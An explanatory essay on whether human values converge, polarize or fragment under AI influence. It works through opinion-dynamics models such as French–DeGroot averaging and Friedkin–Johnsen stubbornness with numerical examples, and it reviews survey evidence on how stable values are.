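# Do Human Values Converge, Polarize or Fragment under AI Influence?

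## What it means for a society's values to settle

A society's values are the things its members hold important in life, such as security, freedom or caring for others. Experience, argument and the example of other people change these values. They also change without anyone changing their mind, as the old die and young people who grew up under other conditions take their place. Together, these changes make up a society's value-updating process. AI systems now take part in it when people ask chatbots for advice, write with their help or read what recommendation systems pick out for them. Suppose AI ought to leave people free to keep revising their values. That revision might lead everyone to agree, divide people into two opposed camps or many groups, or never settle.

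Most work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people want) takes present preferences as the target. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that AI helps change those preferences, and they want designers to govern how AI affects the way preferences form. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor block legitimate ones. The second requirement guards against lock-in, a state in which one set of values dominates and has become very hard to change. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), even broad agreement today would go out of date, so developers might have to ask people again at intervals, for instance by a vote. But keeping values open to change does not show where they will end up, and some proposals depend on that. "Coherent extrapolated volition", for example, would have AI act on what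 people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which works only if those idealized wishes agree at least in part.

### Turning views into numbers

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how views change when people influence one another over a network. It begins by turning each view into a number. In the European Social Survey, which has questioned people in more than 30 countries since 2002, respondents use a scale from 0 to 10 to say whether European unification has gone too far or should go further. A modeller can rescale their answers to run from 0 to 1. Several values at once need a list of numbers, called a vector. Someone who cares a great deal about security and little about novelty might be (0.9, 0.2). This step leaves out people's reasons, and any difference between two people who chose the same number but meant different things by it.

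The influence network records who listens to whom. Modellers often write it as an influence matrix, W, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the weight that person i gives to person j's view. Each row sums to 1. If Ann gives weight 0.6 to her own view, 0.3 to Ben's and 0.1 to Carla's, her row is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

An update rule then turns today's views into tomorrow's. If Ann stands at 0.2, Ben at 0.5 and Carla at 0.9, and the rule is a weighted average, Ann moves to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. Under other rules, she copies one acquaintance at random, adopts the most common view around her, or moves away from a view she finds repellent. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, define a model by its network, its starting views, its update rule, and the less obvious but important choice of whether everyone updates at the same moment or only some people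 at a time.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, models other influences on a person's values besides other people. In the model, a person's value vector moves under four forces: small random changes, a pull towards the average of their neighbours' values, a pull towards a personal AI assistant's estimate of the person's values, and a pull towards whatever values are advantageous under current conditions.

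### Consensus, polarization, fragmentation

People's views can be represented as positions on a line numbered from 0 to 10. In consensus, everyone holds the same position, whichever it is. In polarization, half the people are near 0 and half are near 10, with nobody in the middle. In fragmentation, people form three or more separate groups, for example at 1, 5 and 9. A regime is the range of conditions under which a model produces one of these outcomes.

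Real populations are messier, and different measures of consensus can give different results. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, compares two populations choosing between no, neutral and yes. The first splits into 85% no, 0% neutral and 15% yes, and the second into 10% no, 80% neutral and 10% yes. The first is closer to consensus if we measure the size of the majority, but the second is closer if we measure spread, because few of its members are far apart. A study's finding of "convergence" may therefore depend partly on its choice of measure. Values can also become less varied while the population remains far from consensus, which is called homogenization.

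A survey that reports each question separately cannot distinguish polarization from fragmentation. For example, a country may divide evenly on each of two yes-or-no questions. If everyone who answers yes to the first also answers yes to the second, the country has two camps. If the answers are unrelated, it has four groups of equal size. Either way, the survey shows a 50–50 split on each question.

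The word "polarization" has more than one meaning. Psychologists speak of "group polarization" when members of a discussion group all move towards an extreme, which may well leave them in consensus. Political scientists speak of "affective polarization" when supporters of rival parties dislike each other, which we cannot infer from their positions on an issue.

### Five questions about an endpoint

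A stable endpoint is a state that the process reaches and returns to after small disturbances. The term combines several properties that can occur separately, as an example with two people shows. One person's view is at 0 and the other's is at 1, and each always adopts the other's view outright.

The rule has many resting states, because it changes nothing whenever the two people agree, whatever the number. With the same people and the same rule, whether they reach one depends on timing. They agree after a single step if they take turns, but if both switch at the same moment, they swap numbers and keep swapping forever.

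The endpoint is not unique, since they could settle at 0 or at 1. Which one they reach depends on who moves first, and if they had started with other views, they would have ended with other views. Whether an endpoint is unique is a separate question from whether it depends on history. A process might have several possible endpoints and still reach the same one from nearly every starting point, in which case the others would hardly matter in practice.

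The last question is what happens after a disturbance. Suppose the pair agree at 0.4 and some event nudges one of them to 0.5. Taking turns, they agree again at once, but perhaps on 0.5. A whole society could likewise return to agreement after every nudge, yet a series of nudges could move it to almost any position.

Conditions outside the conversation can hold values in place. If only the fourth force in the model of Tomašev and colleagues acts, then at each step a person closes a fixed fraction w of the gap between their values and those that current conditions reward. If conditions stand still, everyone's values approach the same resting state wherever they start, and return to it after a small push. If conditions instead shift by a steady amount v at every step, the person never catches up, and the gap settles at v/w, which is 0.1 when w = 0.1 and v = 0.01. Their values then keep moving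 at the same steady rate as conditions. If technology keeps changing the conditions people live under, this steady movement may be a better picture of their values than any resting state.

Values can also go unchanged for a long time without being stable. *Metastability and phase transition in a social network model with multiple opinions* (2026) describes systems that stay near one state most of the time but rarely and unpredictably jump to another. It suggests looking for this pattern in case law and financial markets. Stable values are not necessarily good ones either, since locked-in values would pass the disturbance test very well.

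### How values differ from opinions and facts

Most of the research concerns opinions, and Starnini and colleagues note that researchers often formalize values in much the same way. This shared notation can obscure how factual beliefs, opinions and values differ. A factual belief can be checked against evidence, so a group that converges on a wrong estimate can discover its error. An opinion is a subjective judgement, usually about something fairly specific, such as a policy or a party. Values are more abstract. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) describes them as ideals that guide a life and that, unlike attitudes, do not easily change with circumstances. Values also compete with one another. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which the paper uses, a person who gives high priority to novelty and independence will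 tend to give lower priority to tradition and security. Often there is no agreed truth to check a value against, and philosophers dispute whether there could be one.

Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) conclude in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* that people perceive their moral convictions as objectively and universally true, and that these convictions are comparatively resistant to influence from peers or authorities. Earlier studies reviewed by Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that the more moral an attitude seems to people, the more they resist a group that disagrees. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and found that the values people ranked highest in importance also tended to change least.

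Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years to measure how stable their values were. They correlated people's scores on each value between surveys, where a correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank relative to the others. The correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Steady drift would have lowered the twelve-year correlation much more, so much of the short-run movement is probably noise in how people answer. The lasting change came mainly from the youngest generation.

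American data show the same pattern for a wider mix of attitudes and habits. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) tested whether changed answers tend to stay changed. They used 183 questions from a survey that interviewed the same people three times over about four years, which gave them 536 sets of data. A settled disposition, in which people's answers vary around a fixed baseline, fitted better in 71% of the sets, even though the test leaned towards finding lasting revision. Lasting revision fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

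Four years is short, though. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on longer-running panels and allows for lasting change after early life. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found that German adults' values continue to develop, but more slowly than in youth. The two views may be closer than they sound. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues examined 610 survey items from five countries and found that individuals' answers commonly change, but that this change accounts for only a small share of the lasting variation in answers.

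So a model borrowed from opinion research, in which every adult keeps averaging their views with their neighbours', will probably make values change too fast. Most such models give too little weight to influence on the young and to the replacement of one generation by the next. If someone's view of a policy shifts during a ten-minute experiment, that doesn't show that their values shifted.

### Where AI enters

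An AI intermediary is an AI system that answers, edits, summarizes, selects or tailors what people say to or read from one another. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) examines how AI affects the way cultural traits arise, how they pass between people and which of them spread. An AI intermediary can play a role in each of these three processes, and each role affects a different part of the calculation.

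As a source, the AI contributes views of its own, as when someone asks a chatbot what to think about euthanasia. The model adds the AI's view to the others a person hears and weights it by that person's AI reliance, β. If Ann's β is 0.2 and the AI's answer is 0.8, her view moves from 0.36, where her friends had brought it, to (1 − 0.2) × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.45.

An AI acting as an editor changes what one person says before another reads it. If a writing assistant softens Carla's message from 0.9 to 0.7, Ann ends at 0.34 instead of 0.36, even though Carla has not changed her mind and Ann trusts her as much as before.

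As a selector, the AI determines whose views people see. Kanwal and Tran stress that platforms steer people less by persuading them than by ranking content and controlling its visibility. If a feed shows Ann more of Carla and less of Ben, so that their weights swap, she moves to 0.44.

That is almost the same shift as the chatbot produced. Someone who measured only Ann's shift could not tell whether an AI had argued with her or reordered her feed, and the two cases would need quite different remedies. A single assistant can also find articles, summarize them and then give its own opinion, all in one sitting.

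### What the evidence can reach

A researcher can start the same society a thousand times only in a model, so mathematics is the natural tool for asking whether a society's values have a single endpoint or one that depends on history. A proof holds for every society that meets its assumptions, but real societies may not meet them, and the models have a poor record so far. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, fitted four models to earlier waves of the European Social Survey and used them to predict later ones. They chose six series that had changed considerably, including British attitudes to immigration and religious belief in Portugal. None of the models consistently beat the prediction that nothing would change, and they tended to fit best with social influence switched off. Four models and six series are only part of the field,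 and the test favours models that give the same result on every run. Still, the results are a reason to use such models to work out what could happen, and to be wary of them as forecasts.

Some researchers now simulate each person with a language model that argues in ordinary words. This includes the reasons people give for their opinions, which simulations that represent opinions as numbers leave out, but the results may reflect the language model more than people. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, ran comparable debates with two language models and got different patterns of opinion change.

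Experiments on people can establish causes because participants are randomly assigned to use the AI or not. They can also repeat the same social process in separate groups to see whether the outcomes match. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites studies in which large groups with no contact between them invented categories from scratch and arrived at similar systems, which suggests that some outcomes depend little on the starting point. But experiments seldom last longer than a few months, and naming unfamiliar things is very different from deciding what matters in life.

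Surveys cover decades and whole countries, but each country has only one history, so they have trouble separating the effect of AI from that of everything else that happened in the same years. Surveys that don't follow the same individuals also can't separate the effect of growing older from that of belonging to a particular generation. The wording of a question affects the answer too. People rate a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

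Measurements of AI systems in public use show what the systems produce and how people use them, but not what readers come to believe. Guilbeault and colleagues see a deeper difficulty because the same systems now both describe a culture and act within it. A more precise picture of where the culture stands may therefore come with a less accurate forecast of where it is heading, which they liken to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. This analogy is unproven, but it gives a reason to distrust long extrapolations from present data.

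We can use philosophical argument to judge whether an outcome would deserve respect, but not to predict which outcome will occur. That judgment depends on how a society reached its values as well as on what they are. A population that agrees because everyone consulted the same chatbot could hold exactly the same values as one that agrees after a century of argument.

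## Models in which people average each other's views

In the best-known model of mutual influence, everyone updates as Ann did, replacing their view in each round with a weighted average of the views from the round before. If x(t) lists everyone's views after t rounds and W is the influence matrix, the rule is

x(t+1) = W x(t).

The weights never change, and nobody joins or leaves. Each round multiplies the views by the matrix W, so after t rounds x(t) = Wᵗ x(0). The matrix and the starting views therefore determine all later views.

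This rule is usually called French–DeGroot. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017), the social psychologist John French published a special case in 1956, in which people give equal weight to everyone they hear. French wanted to measure social power, a person's ability to move the group's final view. Morris DeGroot reached the general form in 1974 while working on the statistical problem of how a panel of experts could merge their separate probability estimates into one.

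### An example with three people

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla now start at 0, 0.4 and 1. Ann and Carla never talk to each other. Each gives half her weight to herself and half to Ben, while Ben gives half to himself and a quarter to each of them. The rows of W are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0, 0.5, 0.5).

| Round | Ann | Ben | Carla | Gap between Ann and Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
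| 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3875 | 0.45 | 0.5125 | 0.125 |

The gap halves every round and is less than 0.01 after seven. All three views approach 0.45, slightly below the plain average of the starting views, 0.467.

### Why the gap closes

An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest view in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. This doesn't guarantee agreement, because two people who keep swapping different views stay within that range but never agree. Two further conditions together guarantee agreement.

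One condition is that influence can travel from anyone to anyone, directly or through other people, as it travels from Ann to Carla through Ben. The other is that the network has no fixed cycle. A network has a fixed cycle if every loop of attention from a person back to that person has a length, counted in links, that is a multiple of the same number greater than 1. Views can then circulate forever. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) give an example in which nobody puts any weight on their own view. The first person listens equally to the second and third, the second copies the first, and the third copies the second. The loops have lengths 2 and 3, and the group reaches consensus. If the third person copies the first instead, every loop has an even length and the views may never settle. When influence can travel from anyone to anyone,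 one person who gives some weight to their own current view is enough to prevent a fixed cycle.

Under both conditions, after enough rounds everyone's view contains some share of everyone else's starting view. In the example this takes two rounds, after which Ann's view is 0.375 of her own starting view, 0.5 of Ben's and 0.125 of Carla's. If m is the smallest share in anyone's view, the person with the highest view has mixed in at least m of the lowest starting view, and the person with the lowest has mixed in at least m of the highest. The gap between the highest and lowest views is therefore at most 1 − 2m times its original size. The same reasoning applies to each later stretch of the same length, so the gap shrinks toward zero. Because the highest view never rises and the lowest never falls, the views must converge on a single number.

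### One closed group or two

People can reach consensus even if not everyone influences everyone else. A group is closed if its members all influence one another, directly or through other members, and listen to nobody outside it. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, a network reaches consensus from every starting point if and only if it has only one closed group and that group has no fixed cycle. That group's influence then reaches everyone in the network.

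If a group listens only to its own members and everyone else gives it some weight, the people outside the group have no say in the result. For example, if a million people give 99% of their weight to one another and 1% to a pair of friends who listen only to each other and to themselves, the million will end up at whatever view the two friends agree on. An AI system that many people consult, but whose views don't respond to theirs, would be in the friends' position.

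When there are two closed groups, each reaches its own agreement, and neither influences the other. Anyone who listens to both settles in between. If one group agrees on 0.2 and the other on 0.9, a person who gives weight 0.3 to the first, 0.2 to the second and 0.5 to themselves ends at 0.48. People with different weights can end at different points, so a society with two closed groups can end up with two positions or many. A person who listens to nobody else counts as a closed group of one, so two completely stubborn people with different views are enough to prevent consensus.

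Whether views converge depends only on which weights are zero. If there are two closed groups and a member of one starts giving even a thousandth of their weight to someone in the other, only one closed group remains, and consensus is again inevitable.

### Whose views count

The consensus is a weighted average of the starting views, s x(0), where s is the row of influence weights. Starting one round later, from W x(0), leads to the same consensus, so s x(0) = sW x(0). This holds for any starting views, so s = sW.

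In the example, this equation makes Ann's influence equal to half of itself plus a quarter of Ben's, so her influence is half of his. Carla's is also half of Ben's. Since the three influences sum to 1, they are 0.25 for Ann, 0.5 for Ben and 0.25 for Carla, and the consensus is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.45. More generally, as Golub and Jackson put it, influential people are those whom other influential people trust.

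A person's influence also depends on how much they listen to others. Suppose Ben divides his attention equally among himself, Ann and Carla, while they listen to him as before. In this version, which Proskurnikov and Tempo work out, Ben's influence falls from 0.5 to 3/7, or about 0.43.

### Why the rule does not fix which agreement

Each row of W sums to 1, so if Ann, Ben and Carla all hold the same view c, every weighted average of their views is also c. Every state of agreement is therefore a resting state, and which one the group reaches depends on its starting views. Starting from 0, 0.4 and 1, the group settles at 0.45. If Carla had started at 0.6 instead of 1, the group would have agreed on 0.35 with the same weights.

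The same is true after a disturbance. If an event moves Ben from 0.45 to 0.55, the group comes to agree again, but on 0.5. If it moves Ann by the same amount instead, they agree on 0.475. The group returns to agreement after any disturbance, but no single consensus is stable, because a disturbance can change the value they agree on.

When people hold views on several topics, the basic rule averages each topic separately. In *DeGroot Dynamics on Multiplex Networks with Directed and Acyclic Interlayer Connectivities*, Zender, Shi and colleagues (2026) connect the topics, so that a person's view on one depends partly on their own views on more basic ones. They prove that if influence can travel from anyone to anyone on the most basic topics, which they call fundamental beliefs, people end in consensus on every topic, whatever their starting views on the less basic ones. This would mean that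 a society that agreed on its values would come to agree on policy too. But the model assumes that everyone derives one view from another with the same weights, which rules out a common kind of political dispute, in which two people both value freedom but disagree about what it requires.

### How long agreement takes

An eigenvector of W is a pattern of views that a round of averaging only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The example has three such patterns. Full agreement, (1, 1, 1), has eigenvalue 1, so it stays as it is. The pattern (1, 0, −1), with Ann and Carla equally far from Ben on opposite sides, has eigenvalue 0.5. The pattern (1, −1, 1), with Ben on one side and the other two together on the other, has eigenvalue 0 and vanishes in a single round. The starting views are a mixture of all three:

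(0, 0.4, 1) = 0.45 × (1, 1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, 0, −1) + 0.05 × (1, −1, 1).

After the first round, all remaining disagreement follows the second pattern and halves each round. In general, the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value, λ₂, determines the long-run pace of convergence. According to Golub and Jackson, the time to reach consensus is roughly proportional to −1/log|λ₂|.

Suppose each person moves only 2% as far in each round as in the example, so that Ann keeps weight 0.99 on her own view and gives 0.01 to Ben. The influence weights and the consensus stay the same, but λ₂ rises to 0.99, and the gap takes 69 rounds to halve instead of one. A round has no fixed length in the model. If it lasts a year, the gap takes 69 years to halve, and many of the people involved will have died by then.

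Divided societies converge slowly in the same way. If two groups of equal size start at 0 and 1, and each member gives 1% of their weight to the other group, the gap shrinks by only 2% per round. After ten rounds, the groups are still 0.82 apart. A survey taken then would show two camps, even though the society is moving toward consensus. Golub and Jackson identify the tendency to associate with similar people as one common cause of such delays.

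### When the network keeps changing

People make new friends, drop old ones and hear from different strangers every day, so a fixed W is unrealistic. In Luc Moreau's *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems* (2003; journal version 2005), each person averages their own view with those of whoever they hear in that round, using weights that never become extremely large or small. The group reaches consensus if there is some fixed length of time such that, in every period of that length, the links that appear would together let one person's influence reach everyone else. No one has to be able to reach everyone in a single round. If listening is always mutual, a weaker condition is enough, and the gaps between contacts can keep growing. Both *Convergence to consensus in multiagent systems and the lengths of inter-communication intervals* (2011) and *Consensus in Multiagent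 Systems under communication failure* (2024) prove more general results that include Moreau's condition for one-way listening.

When the network changes over time, the final view is even harder to predict, because it depends on the order in which people heard one another as well as on their starting views. Moreau gives no formula for it.

Moreau also observes that additional communication can prevent agreement. For example, Ann never changes her view. Ben repeatedly spends some time listening to her, and after each of these spells Carla listens to Ben once, so Carla's view gradually approaches Ann's. This can change if Ben also listens to Carla just before each time she listens to him, for longer each time. He then already holds almost exactly her view when she listens to him, so she barely moves, and his view keeps moving back and forth between Ann's and Carla's forever. If each listener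 gives half the weight to the other person's view, and Ben listens to Carla for one round, then two, then three and so on, Ann and Carla will always remain more than half their original distance apart. Moreau's condition fails here because there is no upper limit on the wait between the times Carla listens to Ben.

### When the agreement is also accurate

The consensus in these models need not be a good one. Golub and Jackson ask when it is at least true. In their model there is a correct answer, such as the probability of some event, and each person starts with that answer plus an error. The errors are independent and average out to zero, so an outsider who collected all the starting views from a large society could estimate the answer very precisely. Golub and Jackson ask whether people can do as well by repeatedly averaging what their acquaintances tell them.

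People who average each other's views can reach an accurate consensus if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero as the society grows. The error in the consensus is the sum of everyone's individual errors, weighted by their influence. If everyone's influence is tiny, the errors cancel, but if one person keeps a fixed share of the influence, that share of their error remains however many others join.

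A leader needs little attention from each person to gain such a share. Suppose everyone else gives 10% of their weight to the leader and keeps the rest for themselves, while the leader gives 10% to the others combined and keeps 90%. By Golub and Jackson's formula, the leader holds half of all the influence, regardless of the society's size. That share would shrink if the leader gave more weight to the others. When listening is mutual and people weight all their contacts equally, a person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts. The only obstacle to accuracy in that case is someone whose share of all the links stays large as the society grows.

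How quickly people agree does not indicate how accurate their shared view will be. If everyone adopts one person's view, they agree immediately but inherit that person's mistake. When people instead give nearly all the weight to their own views and spread the rest evenly over everyone else's, they get close to the truth, but very slowly.

All of this assumes that there is a truth to find. If there is no correct balance between freedom and security, then nobody's starting view is mistaken, and averaging across a large population has no errors to cancel out. We could still object that it is unfair for one leader to hold half the influence over a society's values, but not that it makes the society's views less accurate. Even if there is a moral truth, people who grew up in the same culture probably share some mistakes, which averaging would preserve.

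### Abelson's puzzle

In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson studied a version of the model in which views change continuously instead of in rounds. It too led to consensus whenever one person's influence could reach everyone. Abelson still expected consensus if people were less swayed by views further from their own. Proskurnikov and Tempo add that this holds if influence weakens without sudden jumps and never falls to zero.

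Averaging readily produces agreement, yet studies of real communities kept finding lasting splits into two camps. Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a model that produced such a split. Robert Axelrod asked a similar question about culture in 1997, and *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) traces much of the last two decades' modelling to Abelson and Axelrod.

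Averaging models could explain continued disagreement in two ways. The camps might not listen to each other, but the separation would have to be complete, because even one weak link between them eventually leads to consensus. Or the camps might be at an early stage of reaching agreement. That could explain differences that are slowly shrinking, but not a society whose extremes are moving apart, because when people only average one another's views, the distance between the highest and lowest views can never grow.

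## Models with people who never fully give way

Neither explanation fits people who talk constantly, influence one another and still disagree after decades. In the 1990s the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed a model in which people listen to those around them but never quite let go of where they started. Each person has a stubbornness, θ, between 0 and 1. In every round they give weight θ to their own starting view and the remaining 1 − θ to the weighted average they would have adopted under French–DeGroot. For the whole group, the rule is

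x(t+1) = Θx(0) + (I − Θ)W x(t).

Here Θ is a table with each person's θ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the same kind of table with ones on the diagonal. If every θ is 0, the model is plain averaging. When θ is above 0, a person's starting view keeps influencing them in every later round. Someone whose θ is 1 never changes their view. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that, unlike many models of opinion, this one has passed experimental tests on small and medium-sized groups.

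Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla start at 0, 0.4 and 1 and listen to one another as before, but each has a stubbornness of 0.5.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Carla | Gap between Ann and Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.425 | 0.819 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.425 | 0.811 | 0.672 |
| Resting state | 0.142 | 0.425 | 0.808 | 0.667 |

The gap closes by a third and then stops. At rest, another round changes nothing, so x = Θx(0) + (I − Θ)W x. Solving for x gives the resting state:

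x = (I − (I − Θ)W)⁻¹ Θx(0).

The matrix in front of x(0) contains the share of each starting view in each final view. Ann's final view is 0.71 of her own starting view, 0.25 of Ben's and 0.04 of Carla's. Carla's is 0.71 of her own, 0.25 of Ben's and 0.04 of Ann's. Ben's is 0.75 of his own and 0.125 each of Ann's and Carla's. Each person's mixture favors their own starting view, whereas plain averaging would give everyone the same mixture.

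### Why the resting state is unique but not a consensus

If two copies of the group have the same anchors but different current views, each person ends up with the same view in both copies. The anchors contribute equally to both, so they don't affect the difference between the copies, and with θ at 0.5 the largest difference at least halves every round. A nudge fades for the same reason. If some event moves Ben from 0.425 to 0.525, the group drifts back to exactly where it was, whereas under plain averaging a nudge of that size to Ben permanently shifted the consensus by 0.05.

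This stability depends on the anchors staying fixed. If the event changes Ben's anchor from 0.4 to 0.5, the group settles at 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83 instead. Proskurnikov and Tempo remark that it may look paradoxical that this model has a stable endpoint, since averaging is so similar and has none. The endpoint is stable because a disturbance in the new model affects only current views. Given anchors therefore lead to only one endpoint, but if the anchors are people's starting views, that endpoint still depends on history.

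The resting state is a consensus only if the anchors already agree. If everyone held the same view c, a stubborn person would move in the next round to θ times their anchor plus (1 − θ) times c, which equals c only if their anchor is also c. One stubborn person with a different anchor is therefore enough to break the agreement.

According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, the resting state is unique and stable if and only if everybody either has some stubbornness or is influenced, directly or through other people, by somebody who does. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (Tian and Wang, 2016) proves that if a person with no stubbornness (θ = 0) is influenced in this way, that person's starting view has no effect on anybody's final view.

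Even very slight stubbornness can change where people end up. Suppose Ann's θ is 0.01, Ben's is 0 and Carla's is 0.03. Under plain averaging they would agree near 0.45, and after five rounds they seem about to, with views of 0.43, 0.46 and 0.50. But then all three drift upwards together, closing about 1% of the remaining distance per round, until they settle at 0.73, 0.75 and 0.76. They end up closer to Carla's starting view than to Ann's because Carla is three times as stubborn as Ann. *Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model* (2018) shows more generally that as stubbornness shrinks towards zero, people end up almost in consensus, but usually on a different value from the one that plain averaging would give.

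We can also read the model as a game in which people dislike both disagreeing with others and departing from their anchors. Each person's discomfort is θ times the squared distance from their anchor, plus (1 − θ) times the weighted average of their squared distances from the others. The resting state is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can reduce their own discomfort by moving alone. It does not minimize the group's total discomfort, because people don't consider how much their own compromise would reduce the discomfort of others. In the example, the total would be about 4% lower if the three stood at 0.19, 0.45 and 0.76, somewhat closer together than in the resting state.

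This model partly solves Abelson's puzzle. It explains why disagreement can last among people who all influence one another, which averaging could not, but it is less helpful in explaining how two camps form. Final views always lie within the range of the anchors, so the extremes never end up further apart than the anchors are. If people start evenly spread, are equally stubborn and listen equally to everyone, they move closer to the middle but stay evenly spread, so no camps form. The model can still preserve a division that upbringing or history has already produced.

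### Wholly stubborn people

If Ann and Carla are wholly stubborn (θ = 1) and Ben is not stubborn at all, Ann stays at 0 and Carla at 1. Ben gives half his weight to himself and a quarter to each of them, so his view b settles where b = 0.5b + 0.25. He therefore ends at 0.5, the average of Ann's and Carla's views, wherever he started.

Ben ends in the middle because he listens equally to both sides. If he gave Carla three times as much weight as Ann, he would end at 0.75. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ghaderi and Srikant, 2012) examines how final opinions depend on where stubborn people are in the network and how stubborn they are.

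Averaging gives Ben only one possible endpoint. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (2020) instead considers people who choose between two options and adopt whichever is more common among the people they consult. Wholly stubborn people on both sides again prevent consensus, but the rest of the population can have one equilibrium or several, depending on the proportions of stubborn people on each side.

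A simple model shows how larger stubborn groups can make the outcome depend less on where a population starts. Suppose 5% of a large population always say yes, 5% always say no, and everyone else occasionally asks three people at random and adopts the majority answer. If 94% say yes, almost every sample of three has a yes majority, so yes stays at about 94%. Yes can also stay at about 6% for the same reason, and the population moves towards whichever of these levels favours the side that starts ahead. If the stubborn groups are 20% each, neither side can win enough of the samples to keep its lead, and the population settles at an even split from any start.

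### When people meet at random

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people hear from everyone they listen to in every round. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010), people meet one other person at a time, at random moments, and after each meeting the listener moves part of the way towards the other person's view. Some people, who could stand for leaders, political parties or media outlets, never change their views.

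In the simplest case, Ben keeps meeting either Ann, whose view is 0, or Carla, whose view is 1, with equal chances, and each time he moves halfway to the view he hears. He never settles, because sooner or later he will meet Carla ten times in a row and be almost at 1, and at some other time he will meet Ann ten times in a row and be almost at 0.

We can still work out how his views are distributed. In binary notation, 0.1 means one half and 0.01 means one quarter. When Ben moves halfway to 0, a 0 is inserted right after the point in his old view, and when he moves halfway to 1, a 1 is inserted there. After many meetings, the digits of his view record whom he has met, latest first. Since each meeting is like a coin toss, every sequence of digits is equally likely, and so is every view between 0 and 1. Each meeting also shifts the digits of his starting view one place to the right, so after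 ten meetings they make a difference of less than 0.001.

Over a long period, Ben's average view approaches 0.5, the value he settled at before. He strays further from it the more he moves at each meeting. If he moves a fraction q of the way each time, the variance of his view is q/(4(2 − q)). His typical distance from 0.5 (the standard deviation) is 0.29 when he moves halfway and 0.11 when he moves a tenth of the way.

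Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if everyone in a network is open to influence, directly or indirectly, from some stubborn person, the long-run distribution of the others' views doesn't depend on where they started, and neither do their averages over time. If stubborn people with different views can reach someone, that person's views will fluctuate forever and never settle into lasting agreement with anyone else's. Each person's long-run average depends on their position in the network. For example, if two people stand in a line between a stubborn person with view 0 and another with view 1, their long-run averages are one third and two thirds.

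This is a different kind of stability from the resting state in the table. If something disturbs Ben's view, then after enough meetings the chance of finding it in any given range is the same as it would have been without the disturbance. But he has no particular view to return to, so we can ask how much of his life he will spend above 0.8, but not which view he will finally hold.

The difference would be hard to see in national averages. Acemoglu and colleagues find that in large, well-mixed societies with relatively few links to stubborn people, most people's opinions have nearly the same long-run average and swing by nearly the same amount. People may still disagree at any given moment, because their swings may be almost unrelated. A survey could find a steady average every year while individuals kept changing their answers. Vaisey and Kiley's American respondents look somewhat like this,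 since most of their answers varied around a fixed baseline, though careless answering would produce the same pattern.

### When each discussion starts where the last one ended

In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, people's anchors never change. That may be reasonable for one meeting, but over years people might come to treat their last compromise as their own position. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla, each with a stubbornness of 0.5, hold a series of discussions, and each person's final view in one discussion becomes their anchor in the next. They end the first discussion at 0.14, 0.43 and 0.81, the second at 0.24, 0.44 and 0.68, and the third at 0.31, 0.44 and 0.60. The gap between Ann and Carla shrinks by a third each time and is below 0.02 after ten discussions. All three approach 0.45, as they did when nobody was stubborn.

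Consensus returns because a whole discussion works like one round of averaging, so repeating the discussion repeats the averaging. The matrix that turns anchors into final views is itself an influence matrix, and in the example everyone gives some weight to everyone. Tian and Wang give the condition for consensus when nobody is wholly stubborn and every closed group contains at least one partly stubborn person. A series of discussions then leads to consensus from any starting views if and only if some partly stubborn person can influence all the other partly stubborn people, directly or through others.

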